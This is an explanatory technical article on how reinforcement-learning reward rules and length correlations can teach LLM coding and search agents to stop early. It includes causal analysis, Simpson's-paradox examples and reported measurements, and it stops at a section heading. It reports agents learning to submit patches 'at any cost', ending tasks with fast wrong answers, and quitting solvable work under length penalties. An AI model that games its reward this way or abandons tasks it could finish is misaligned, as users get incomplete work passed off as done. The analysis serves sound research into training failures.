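# Spurious correlations between trajectory length and correctness in reinforcement learning, and agents that learn to give up early

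## Agents, trajectories and the reward they are trained on

In reinforcement learning, a correlation between trajectory length and correctness is spurious when the time an agent works on a task is linked to its success but does not cause it. Reinforcement learning scores the result of a program's actions, then makes the actions that preceded a good score more likely. If short attempts happen to get good scores, the program can learn to stop early, even on tasks it would have solved with more work. The problem mainly concerns agents that run on large language models. These agents read files, run commands or search the web over dozens of steps, and they usually end their own work by issuing a command.

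Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report saying that a program crashes when a date field is empty. After 5 turns, the agent has opened the file named in the error message and added a line that skips empty dates. It could submit that patch, or it could continue to 20 turns, reproduce the crash, trace the empty date to the code that loads the settings, repair that code and run the project's tests. The agent cannot see the tests that will decide its score. The quick patch passes if those tests check only for the crash, and another 15 turns would then be a waste. If they also check the settings, only the longer attempt earns a reward.

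### Trajectories and how they end

A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt through every action and observation to the end. Many papers call it a rollout or an episode. A turn is one action by the agent, such as a shell command, together with the environment's response. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) writes the history at turn $t$ as $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, where the $a$'s are actions, the $o$'s are observations and $o_0$ contains the bug report. The agent chooses actions using its policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, which gives each possible next action a probability given the history. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

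Trajectory length can be measured in turns or in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A trajectory with few turns can still have many tokens, because a turn can hold anything from one short command to several pages of reasoning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training distributes credit among an agent's actions, gives a typical range of 10 to more than 100 turns for agent trajectories. It cites one software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Length here means turns unless the text says tokens.

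A trajectory can end in three ways. The agent can choose to end it, as the agent trained by Golubev and colleagues does with a submit command that takes no arguments. The task can end it, as when a game is won or lost. Or the trajectory can be truncated, meaning that a limit on turns, tokens or time cuts it off. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained another software-repair agent under all three limits (150 turns, 108,000 tokens of context and 5,400 seconds) and recorded for each trajectory whether the agent had submitted or which limit had stopped it. This record matters because a truncated trajectory may contain a correct patch that the agent never submitted.

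In classic reinforcement learning, the environment typically decides when an episode ends. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that with language models, the policy determines the length, which then influences training. For the coding agent, submitting is an action with some probability at every turn, and training can change that probability just as it can change the probability of opening a file. Small shifts in the probability of submitting have large effects on trajectory length. An agent that submitted with a probability of 5% at each turn, whatever had happened before, would work for 20 turns on average. At 20%, the average would be 5 turns. A real policy takes the history into account, so this calculation is only a rough illustration of how much a trajectory's length can depend on one action.

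### One round of training

An outcome reward is a single score given at the end of a trajectory. Golubev and colleagues give 1 for a patch that passes the validation tests and 0 for any other. Song and colleagues use the same rule, and require a patch to pass every test that reproduces the bug and every test that checks whether the patch has broken anything else. The score doesn't depend on length, so a correct patch gets 1 whether it took 5 turns or 20. A careless patch gets the same 0 as one that is missing a single line. Golubev and colleagues note that this kind of reward encourages their agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when a solution is unlikely. This is because a wrong patch scores no worse than an admission of failure.

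Training alternates between collecting trajectories and updating the policy. *ROSE* (2026), a paper on the computing side of agent training, describes this cycle. The system starts several copies of each task from the same initial state. In each copy, the agent alternates between observing and acting until the attempt ends, and a separate program then scores the result. The system uses these scores to update the model's parameters, and the next round begins with the updated policy. In the first stage of their training, Golubev and colleagues drew 300 problems per round and sampled 10 trajectories for each, a total of 3,000 attempts per round.

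The update itself follows a formula that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give as the most common estimate of the policy gradient. With the history $h_t$ in the place of their state, it reads

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\hat A_t\right].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action $a_t$ more likely after the history $h_t$. The factor $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, which is how much better the action or the whole trajectory turned out than a reference value, the baseline. The symbol $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ means an average over the sampled actions. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage determines the strength of the effect.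 The baseline is needed because a raw score is not very informative by itself. Success is more informative on a task that the agent nearly always fails than on one that it nearly always solves.

The two algorithms that dominate this field differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, trains a value function alongside the policy. The value function predicts the remaining reward from the history so far, and an action has a positive advantage if it leaves the agent with better prospects than predicted. Different turns of one trajectory can therefore receive different advantages. PPO also reuses each batch of trajectories for several updates. It clips these updates so that, with the usual setting, moving an action's probability more than 20% from its value when the agent took the action brings no further gain in the training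 objective.

For a language model the value function is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, which takes a great deal of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ trajectories for the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of trajectory $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)},$$

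where $R_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that the coding agent attempts the date bug ten times and succeeds four times. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure one of about −0.82. If all ten had succeeded, or all ten had failed, every advantage would be zero and the group would teach the policy nothing.

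GRPO applies that one number to every token the agent produced in the trajectory. As Zhang observes, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 then causes dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty as the mistake. A value function can distinguish between turns. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 2,048 trajectories of a search agent and found that differences between turns made up a median of 89.5% of the variation in value estimates within a trajectory. Plain GRPO cannot use these differences.

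Suppose the four successes were quick patches that the agent submitted at turn 5, and the six failures were 20-turn investigations. The update makes every action in the quick attempts more likely, including the submit command. It makes the actions in the long attempts less likely, even the ones that reproduced the crash and found where the empty date came from. The calculation is the same whether the quick patches were a better approach to this bug or lucky guesses. Some update rules also add their own length biases.

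### What length costs and what it buys

Capping or penalizing trajectory length saves money, whatever else it does to the agent, because sampling takes up most of the time in this kind of training and a few long attempts take up most of the sampling time. *Libra* (2026) reports that the longest 10% of trajectories on a set of software tasks accounted for over half of the total sampling time. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the sampling time from 30 to 2,850 seconds, a factor of 95, while the update time grew by a factor of only 3.9. If a system waits for every trajectory before it updates, the slowest one determines when the update can start, and *Heddle* (2026) found that the slowest took more than four times as long as the median.

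Trajectories with more turns can be less likely to succeed even when a higher turn limit helps an agent solve more problems. Song and colleagues collected trajectories from two strong models on four sets of software problems, and on all four the share of solved problems fell as the number of turns rose. But when they raised their own finished agent's limit from 25 turns to 150, it solved more problems, reaching 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, with little further gain beyond 125 turns. *IterResearch* (2025) reports a steeper rise for a web-search agent, from 5.5% accuracy with 2 turns to 50.1% with a limit of 2,048, although the agent used only 80.1 turns on average under that limit.

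Both patterns can hold at once, because hard problems take more turns and also defeat the agent more often. Experiments that vary the turn limit are better evidence of what more work achieves, because they keep the agent and the tasks fixed. They still do not settle the case of the coding agent at turn 5, because being cut off by a tight limit is different from submitting with turns to spare. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) shows this difference in a search agent. Most of the agent's successes came before the limit, and their median length did not clearly grow when the limit rose. Many of the failures had run out of turns, and a higher limit helped mainly on difficult questions.

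### Skill or giving up

Average trajectory length can rise or fall during training while the agent improves. It grew in both software projects. Golubev and colleagues doubled the maximum number of turns in the second stage of training, and the average number of steps increased markedly as the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0%. Song and colleagues also found that the number of turns and the reward increased together.

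Trajectory length fell in two projects on search agents. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports that a medical search agent's responses became steadily shorter as the reward rose, and that the agent finished more questions within its budget on both browsing tests. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent whose trajectories became shorter at every level of difficulty, most of all on questions it could already solve. That agent also improved on the hardest questions. Among those that had taken 150 to 200 steps, it became able to solve, on some attempts, more than 20% of the ones it had never solved before. A policy that had only learned to quit would not produce that result, so the shorter trajectories seem to reflect skill.

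*RTPO* (2026) reports on an agent being trained on airline customer-service tasks. Between steps 10 and 40, the average length of failed trajectories fell from 13.30 turns to 5.50, while the success rate rose from 15.63% to 56.25%. Part of that drop in length was clearly an improvement, because at the start more than a third of all trajectories ran on without reaching a proper end. By step 50, failed trajectories averaged 2.84 turns, every failure came within five turns, and the success rate had fallen to 40.63%. The paper describes these later failures as fast but incorrect endings and suggests that the agent may have over-trained on a small set of tasks. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 32 trajectories at each step, so the last decline in success amounts to about five tasks and could be partly chance. Failed trajectories got shorter over the run, except for a rise at step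 40, and someone tracking only their length could have mistaken the whole decrease for a gain in efficiency.

Comparisons between training methods have the same problem. *My FAULT* (2026) reports that its method produced shorter training trajectories than GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, but warns that shorter trajectories do not necessarily mean higher success.

Trajectories can get shorter during training because the agent has become more skilled, because it has learned to give up, or because the training run has broken down and the agent has stopped using its tools. "Giving up" here means ending a trajectory when further work would have raised the chance of success enough to justify the extra turns, and it implies nothing about motive. Whether the coding agent that submits at turn 5 is skilled or giving up depends on how often it would have passed the tests if it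 had continued from that point, which an ordinary training log doesn't record.

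## When a link between short trajectories and correct answers is spurious

The correlation between length and correctness in a training log comes from comparing different attempts, often at different tasks. It is therefore not enough to resolve the case of the coding agent at turn 5, which depends on what would have happened if that one attempt had continued.

### The correlation and the causal question

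Let $Y = 1$ stand for a correct result and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one, and divide the attempts into short and long. The observed gap between them is

$$D_{\text{obs}} = P(Y=1 \mid \text{short}) - P(Y=1 \mid \text{long}),$$

the success rate of the attempts that happened to be short minus the success rate of those that happened to be long. The causal gap is

$$D_{\text{cause}} = P(Y=1 \mid do(\text{short})) - P(Y=1 \mid do(\text{long})).$$

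The symbol $do$, from the mathematics of causation, means that someone sets the length instead of only observing it. The causal gap is therefore the difference between the success rate if every attempt had to stop early and the rate if every attempt had to continue.

The spurious part of the link is the observed gap minus the causal gap, $D_{\text{obs}} - D_{\text{cause}}$. If length has no effect, the causal gap is zero and the whole link is spurious. The link is more misleading when the observed gap favours short attempts but the causal gap favours long ones, because making the agent stop early would then lower its success rate.

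"Setting the length" needs a more precise meaning, because an agent cannot add turns without doing something in them. The natural reading is that the agent continues under its own policy. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the value of a history $h_t$ in this way:

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[Y = 1 \mid h_t, \pi, \text{budget } B - t].$$

This is the probability that the policy $\pi$ succeeds if it resumes from $h_t$ with the turns left in its budget of $B$. For a coding agent, it was estimated by rebuilding the agent's environment as it stood after turn $t$, letting the agent continue from there many times, and running the task's tests on each result.

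The agent in these experiments could still submit whenever it chose. Judging a single decision to submit takes a comparison of two options at the same history. Let $S(h_t)$ be the probability that the work passes if the agent submits it now, and $C(h_t)$ the probability that it passes if the agent has to keep working. Submitting counts as stopping early when

$$C(h_t) - S(h_t) > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the extra turns, in the same units as the reward. The causal gap is an average over all attempts, so it can favour long attempts even when some of them should have ended sooner.

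### Four causal graphs behind the same log

In a causal graph, each quantity is a point and each direct effect is an arrow. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of memory in language-model agents, calls an association between two quantities spurious if they vary together but no path of arrows leads from one to the other. At least four graphs can produce a log in which short attempts succeed more often than long ones.

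Task difficulty can be a confounder, causing both longer trajectories and failure. In a causal graph, the arrows from difficulty to length and from difficulty to correctness can produce a correlation between length and correctness without an arrow between the two.

An early mistake can also make an attempt both longer and less likely to succeed. For example, the coding agent might misread the error message at turn 3 and spend the next 20 turns patching the wrong file. Unlike difficulty, which is the same for every attempt at a task, a misreading can occur in one attempt and not in the next.

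The extra work in a longer trajectory can also directly affect whether the answer is correct. It helps if a test run at turn 15 exposes a fault in the patch, and it hurts if the agent breaks a patch that was already correct.

Finally, selection can create the link. This happens when length and correctness both affect whether a trajectory enters the data, a common effect that statisticians call a collider. For example, a time limit that removes slow successes from the data makes long attempts look worse than they are.

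These graphs can also operate together, and a log that contains only lengths and outcomes cannot separate them.

### Simpson's paradox in 200 attempts

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at easy tasks and 100 at hard ones. Its attempts at the easy tasks are usually shorter.

| | Short attempts | Long attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) | 19 of 20 succeed (95%) |
| Hard tasks | 2 of 20 succeed (10%) | 32 of 80 succeed (40%) |
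| All tasks | 74 of 100 succeed (74%) | 51 of 100 succeed (51%) |

Long attempts do better than short ones on easy tasks and much better on hard ones, but 23 percentage points worse in the pooled data. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because 80 of the 100 short attempts were at easy tasks and 80 of the 100 long attempts were at hard ones.

Suppose the rates are causal, so that if the agent had continued a short attempt, it would have had the same chance of success as in a long attempt at the same type of task. An agent that always stopped early would then succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, or 50% overall. An agent that always continued would succeed on 67.5%. The current mix of short and long attempts gives 62.5%. The observed gap is +23 points in favour of short attempts and the causal gap is −17.5 points, so the spurious part is 40.5 points. Making the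 agent always stop early because of the pooled figures would lower its success rate by 12.5 points.

The example doesn't imply that every attempt should be long. An agent that continued only on hard tasks would succeed on 65%, with the same number of long attempts as in the current mix. Continuing on easy tasks too would take another 100 long attempts and add only five successes. Whether those five successes justify the extra long attempts depends on the cost $c$.

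Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 9,374 trajectories from 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For every agent, failed attempts were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) had reported the same pattern, with differences of 12.6% to 82.5%, without separating easy tasks from hard ones. But the pattern reversed when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared attempts at the same task. Successful attempts averaged 44.0 steps, against 39.6 for failed ones, and were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed.

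The comparison within tasks is also confounded. Each agent made only one attempt per task, so the successes and failures on a task came from different agents. If stronger agents tend to work longer and would solve more tasks anyway, successful attempts will be longer even if the extra steps contribute nothing. The reversal shows that the pooled link is a poor guide to the effect of length, but it doesn't measure that effect.

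*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark of statistical reasoning, points out that the variable that defines the groups in Simpson's paradox has to be a confounder, not a collider. Grouping by a consequence of length can also mislead. For example, comparing only attempts in which the agent had run the project's tests would hide part of the benefit of long attempts, because running tests is one way extra turns help.

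### Why comparing attempts at the same task is not enough

Comparing repeated attempts by one agent at one task removes differences in task difficulty and agent ability. GRPO's group baseline relies on the same kind of comparison. Early mistakes remain a confounder because they differ from attempt to attempt.

Suppose the coding agent attempts the date bug ten times. In five attempts it understands the error message and submits at turn 8, and four of these patches pass. In the other five it misreads the message, tries one patch after another and submits at turn 20, and one of these passes. Short attempts succeed 80% of the time and long ones 20%, on the same task and with the same agent. But if none of the five misled attempts had a working patch at turn 8, stopping there would have lowered their success rate from 20% to zero, so the extra 12 turns helped even though most of the attempts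 that used them failed.

Shen and colleagues provide evidence that coding agents' failed attempts go wrong early. They ran an agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 100 steps, and selected failed attempts at tasks that it had solved between two and six times. For 47 of these failures, they estimated the chance of success at many points by running an average of 331 continuations per attempt. The largest drop in that chance came at a median of 28% of the way through. In 35 of the 47, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. In one attempt, a search command at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class, and the number of successful continuations fell from 9 of 32 to 0 of 32.

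The point after which the agent had almost no chance of success came a median of six steps after the largest drop in that chance, so much of a typical failed attempt took place when the task was already lost. In 30 of the 47 failures, however, the chance of success declined over many steps rather than at a single turning point. Even the full procedure identified the exact step of the largest drop in only 28% of simulated repetitions. The finding that agents often lose tasks early is therefore more reliable than the location of any particular mistake.

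### Measured lengths of correct and incorrect answers

Most measurements of the link come from models that answer mathematics and science questions without tools, so length means the length of the written answer. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) compared four models on three sets of questions. The table gives the average number of tokens in correct and incorrect answers.

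| Model | MATH500, correct / incorrect | AIME 2024, correct / incorrect | MMLU-STEM, correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

Incorrect answers were longer in all twelve comparisons. The difference was smallest for Phi-4 on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and technology questions, where they were 6% longer. It was largest for the two R1-Distill models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, where they were more than three times as long. But the averages pool easy and hard questions, so they have the same weakness as the bottom row of the 200-attempt example. Fatemi and colleagues also attribute part of the growth in length to the PPO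 update itself.

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) shows that question difficulty contributes to the difference in length between correct and incorrect answers when all questions are pooled. The study sampled ten answers to each question from two small reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. On the MATH problems, one model's correct answers averaged 2,907 tokens and its incorrect ones 6,521. The shortest answers came on questions that a model always got right, and the longest on those it always got wrong. The study's limit of 8,000 tokens may have cut off some long answers. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same link between longer answers and errors well below the length limit in nearly all the models it examined, so truncation can't be the only cause.

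Reasoning models' incorrect answers are usually longer than their correct ones, even when researchers compare answers to the same question. *ShorterBetter* (2025) drew ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems from the two R1-Distill models in the table and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect answers. On the same problem, incorrect answers were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger. By contrast, *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found a small gap within questions for all but one of the models not specialized in reasoning.

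*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that in 72% of problems with both correct and incorrect answers, the longer answer was more likely to be wrong. The figure comes from *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025), which tested one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. It compared answers to the same question to control for difficulty, since hard questions produce long answers. The competition has 30 problems, so the 72% represents about 20 questions at most. The model's training also gave smaller rewards for correct answers that were long, which may have strengthened the link.

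Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, tested the link more broadly, using 16 answers per question from each of ten reasoning models. After subtracting each question's average, they found that shorter answers were more often correct for most models, especially on hard mathematics questions. But length predicted errors less consistently than the share of reasoning steps in abandoned branches, which are lines of thought that the model started and then dropped. This fits the graph in which a wrong turn lengthens an answer and makes it more likely to be wrong.

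Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared answers that followed the same plan. They sampled 25 models repeatedly and paired short and long answers to the same question, with the longer one at least 1.5 times the length of the shorter. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, one of these models, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252, which Wang and Reid call spurious. Among answers with the same plan, the link fell to about zero. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models combined, the longer answers were only half a percentage point less accurate on MATH-500. Where longer answers did better, the gain was associated with checking and testing, not with restating or elaborating.

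However, a comparison that holds the plan fixed can't fully address giving up early, because it excludes one of the main things an agent can do with more turns, which is to switch to a better plan. Another turn can also give an agent new information, such as a test result or a file it has never seen, while more reasoning mostly reworks information the model already has. The measurements show that the link is common in written reasoning, but they are weak evidence about what happens when a tool-using agent stops at turn 5.

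### When extra length does cause errors or waste

Some of the link is causal. Feng and colleagues removed failed branches from incorrect answers and had the model continue from the edited text. Accuracy rose substantially, which suggests that failed branches bias the reasoning that follows. Fatemi and colleagues also describe dead ends, which are states from which a correct answer is unlikely. If each further step carries a high enough risk of reaching one, continuing can lower the chance of success. When it does, $C(h_t)$ is smaller than $S(h_t)$ and the agent should submit.

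In some settings, extra reasoning is more often wasteful than harmful. Huang and colleagues located where the correct answer first appeared in a model's reasoning. In one example, the model reached it after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. They found such needless steps in more than half of the samples from all three models they examined. Continuing after the correct answer appears barely changes the chance of success, so stopping is justified even if continuing would use little compute. Shrivastava and colleagues trained a model on the shorter of its sampled answers. This removed 46% to 71% of the extra length that standard GRPO had added, while maintaining accuracy.

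Accuracy often peaks at an intermediate length. In the data of Su and colleagues, one model was most accurate with the second-shortest of its ten answers on MATH and with the fourth-shortest on GSM8K, a set of easier problems. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the peak depends on difficulty. On questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of its correct answers, and was lower for shorter or longer answers. On easy questions length made little difference, and on the hardest ones accuracy was low at any length. Shortening every answer would therefore save tokens with little risk to accuracy on the easy and hardest questions, but would reduce accuracy mainly on the questions the model solves some of the time.

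### An impossible task, a looping agent and a deadline

If an agent has no chance of solving a task, $C(h_t)$ and $S(h_t)$ are both zero, and submitting at turn 5 does not count as stopping early. Such tasks can use a lot of computation. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, all 19 agents failed on 55 of the 500 tasks, and these 55 used 12.4% of the total computation. They are hard to recognize. Twelve of them needed changes to no more than ten lines in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour.

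An agent can fail a task repeatedly even when the task is possible. Shen and colleagues found that one agent failed all eight attempts at 28 of 150 tasks, and a weaker agent failed all eight at 65. An agent with a 31% chance of solving a task would still fail eight times in a row about one time in twenty. If it learns to quit such tasks, it will never produce the success that would show they were possible.

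A looping agent can reach the same state on a solvable task. On one task in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, an agent running on GPT-4 took 36 steps, made edits with 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's test suite. Another agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet in the same software framework, solved the task in 37 steps. Since the two attempts were almost the same length, the looping agent failed because of what it did with its turns. Ending the attempt is still the right decision for that agent, because under its own policy it would use any further turns in the same way.

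Starting again may be better than either continuing or submitting. Shen and colleagues restarted an agent from the beginning at points where they expected a fresh attempt to do better. The new attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing, even though they had only the remaining budget. An agent that ends a hopeless attempt in order to restart is therefore not giving up on the task. If the system allows only one attempt, the comparison is again between $C(h_t)$ and $S(h_t)$.

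A real deadline makes length a cause of failure. If a repair must be in place within ten minutes, a perfect patch after eleven is worthless, and an agent that learns to submit in time has learned something true about the task. But if the limit exists only in training, a habit that helps under it can fail once users allow more time. The value $V(h_t)$ includes the remaining budget for this reason. Shen and colleagues repeated their measurements on ten failed attempts, restoring the full budget at each point. In six attempts, the largest drop in value stayed within three steps of its earlier position. In the other four it came later, so some of the apparent loss had come from the shrinking number of remaining turns rather than the agent's mistakes.

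## Reward rules that pay an agent to finish sooner

Some reward rules give short attempts more reward because they are short, so the link between length and reward is not spurious. These rules subtract reward for every turn, reduce the reward for a late success, or give full reward to unfinished work. An agent that learns to stop at turn 5 under such a rule has followed the rule. If its users wanted a complete repair, the rule is at fault. More varied training tasks would not help, because the rule would favour short attempts on those tasks too.

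### The price at which stopping wins

Suppose the coding agent has a 10% chance of passing the tests if it submits at turn 5, and a 40% chance if it works for another 15 turns. Under a plain outcome reward, continuing is worth 0.40 and submitting 0.10. If the rule also subtracts a cost $k$ for every turn, continuing pays only when

$$0.40 - 15k > 0.10, \quad \text{that is, when } k < 0.02.$$

With a penalty of 0.01 per turn, the extra work adds 0.15 to the total penalty, and the agent still earns more by continuing. With a penalty of 0.03, it adds 0.45, and the agent earns more by submitting, even though its success rate falls from 40% to 10%. If the actual burden of a turn on users is less than 0.02, the higher penalty teaches the agent to stop too early.

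Discounting has a similar effect. It multiplies the final reward by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every turn. Continuing then pays when

$$0.40\,\gamma^{15} > 0.10, \quad \text{that is, when } \gamma > 0.25^{1/15} \approx 0.912.$$

If the factor applies to each token, it has to be much closer to 1. The software-repair set-up that Zhang cites averages roughly 2,000 tokens per turn, which puts the break-even factor at about 0.99995 per token. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma$ to exactly 1, which makes a success worth the same at any length.

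Discounting and per-turn penalties differ on tasks that the agent will probably fail. Discounting leaves the reward for a failure at zero however long the attempt took, while a per-turn penalty makes a long failure worse than a short one. If success earns a reward of 1 and each turn carries a penalty of 0.01, a 20-turn attempt loses 0.20, so an agent with less than about a 20% chance of success gets more reward on average by submitting something immediately.

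Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when discounting is safe. For a policy that succeeds with probability $p$ and whose successful attempts have an average length of $L$, the expected discounted reward is approximately

$$p\,\bigl[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr].$$

When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the one with the highest success rate $p$, and length $L$ only decides between policies that succeed equally often. When $\gamma$ is lower, a policy that finishes sooner can earn more even if it succeeds less often. In a simplified version of the paper's example, one policy always succeeds at step 3 and another succeeds at step 2 with a probability of 90%. The second earns more when $\gamma$ is below 0.9.

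This result describes the best policy in a given set, but training may not find it. Ayoub and colleagues warn that if the model changes too fast, "it learns to stop early and forgets how to reason". They therefore penalized the model for moving away from a recent copy of itself, which they updated periodically.

With these precautions, discounting made answers to mathematics problems shorter with little loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, the average answer from Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct fell from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-4's average answer fell from 1,060 tokens to 708, and its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%. However, for each model, Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount that gave the shortest answers among those that had preserved accuracy in training. The results show that a safe discount existed for these models, but one chosen without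 such a search might not be safe. On a smaller model, stronger discounts shortened answers but could also lower accuracy.

The strongest discount in that test, $1-\gamma = 5 \times 10^{-7}$, takes about 0.03% of the reward from a 600-token answer. By the break-even calculation, it should only break ties. One possible reason such a small discount can still have a large effect is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two correct attempts earn 0.9999 and 0.9998, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one had succeeded and the other had failed. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a research agent with a baseline but without this division, so a gap of 0.02 between two rewards produces advantages of only +0.02 and −0.02. The break-even calculation identifies the best policy under a rule, but not how strongly a training algorithm will favour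 shorter attempts.

Accuracy also depends on which tokens the discount covers. Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reasoning. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5% to 1.0%, because the model sometimes left out formatting that the grader required or dropped zeros from the end of long numbers.

### Length penalties and tightening limits

Many methods leave $\gamma$ at 1 and make the reward depend directly on length. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training reasoning models, introduced a "soft overlong punishment", which applies no penalty up to a threshold length and a growing penalty beyond it. Shortening a response that is already below the threshold does not increase the reward, so the rule only discourages the longest responses.

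ThinkPrune, which Yang and colleagues describe in their survey, sets a hard token limit, gives zero reward to any response that exceeds it, and lowers the limit over successive training rounds. A fixed limit puts no further pressure on length once responses fit under it, but with a falling limit, a response that earned full reward in one round can earn nothing in the next. If the coding agent needed 20 turns for its full repair, lowering the limit to 15 turns and then 10 would eliminate all reward for that repair, while lucky quick patches would still earn it.

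Other designs aim for a particular length. One method in the survey, LCPO, states a target length in the prompt and penalizes departures from it. Another, LEASH, raises its penalty while responses are longer than the target and relaxes it once they are shorter. These rules stop favoring shorter responses once the target is reached, but someone has to choose that target.

A badly placed target can do damage, as Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, found when they trained mathematics models without checking a single answer. Their reward depended only on format and length. With $x$ as the length of a response divided by the maximum length, the length part was

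$$R(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x \le p,\\[2mm] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x > p, \end{cases}$$

which peaks at $x = p$. Four settings of $p$ between 0.4 and 0.8 gave similar results, with an average accuracy of 55.4% to 57.4% on three sets of problems. A model that they trained on the correct answers reached 53.0%. But with $p$ at 0.1, responses kept shrinking throughout training, which limited the model's exploration of other solutions. With $p$ at 1, responses soon grew to the maximum length and the limit cut them off. Within a wide range, then, a reward for length did no harm in written mathematics. At the extremes, length followed the reward, whether or not that helped the model find the answer.

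### Prices on tool calls

Reward rules for agents that search the web or run programs often penalize tool calls. These agents can make many more calls than they need. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 221 trajectories of two agents on GAIA, a test of research questions that require web searches, files and calculations. The model judged that the agents could have dropped or merged 68% of their calls without losing any evidence for the answer.

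However, an agent can learn to make fewer tool calls more easily than it can learn which calls are unnecessary. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) describes agents trained with one reward for correct answers and another for using tools sparingly. The number of calls fell rapidly under both GRPO and PPO, but accuracy did not reliably improve. Standard PPO cut calls the most aggressively, and its accuracy was weaker or more erratic. The paper's method, which protects the correctness reward when combining the two, kept accuracy more stable with a moderate number of calls.

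Other papers also report fewer tool calls or steps without a loss of accuracy. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) adjusts its penalty for tool calls to the difficulty of the question and encourages attempts without tools. The reduction was smaller in models with 3 billion parameters than in models with 7 billion, because the smaller models made fewer redundant calls to begin with. The same penalty per call can therefore remove redundant calls from one model and useful calls from another. *PORTool* (2025) discounts the reward for the outcome, which favours plans with fewer steps, and reports higher accuracy with fewer steps than the next-best training method. It also compares alternative tool calls made from the same point, so discounting may not account for the gain.

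*OTC* (2025) compares tool-call counts only among correct attempts at the same question and gives higher rewards to those with fewer calls. It reports up to 68.3% fewer calls with comparable accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that OTC lost 14.2% in exact-match accuracy. But it gives conflicting accounts of whether OTC was allowed one call or three per question, so the figure is weak evidence against OTC.

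### How OTC-PO stopped calling tools

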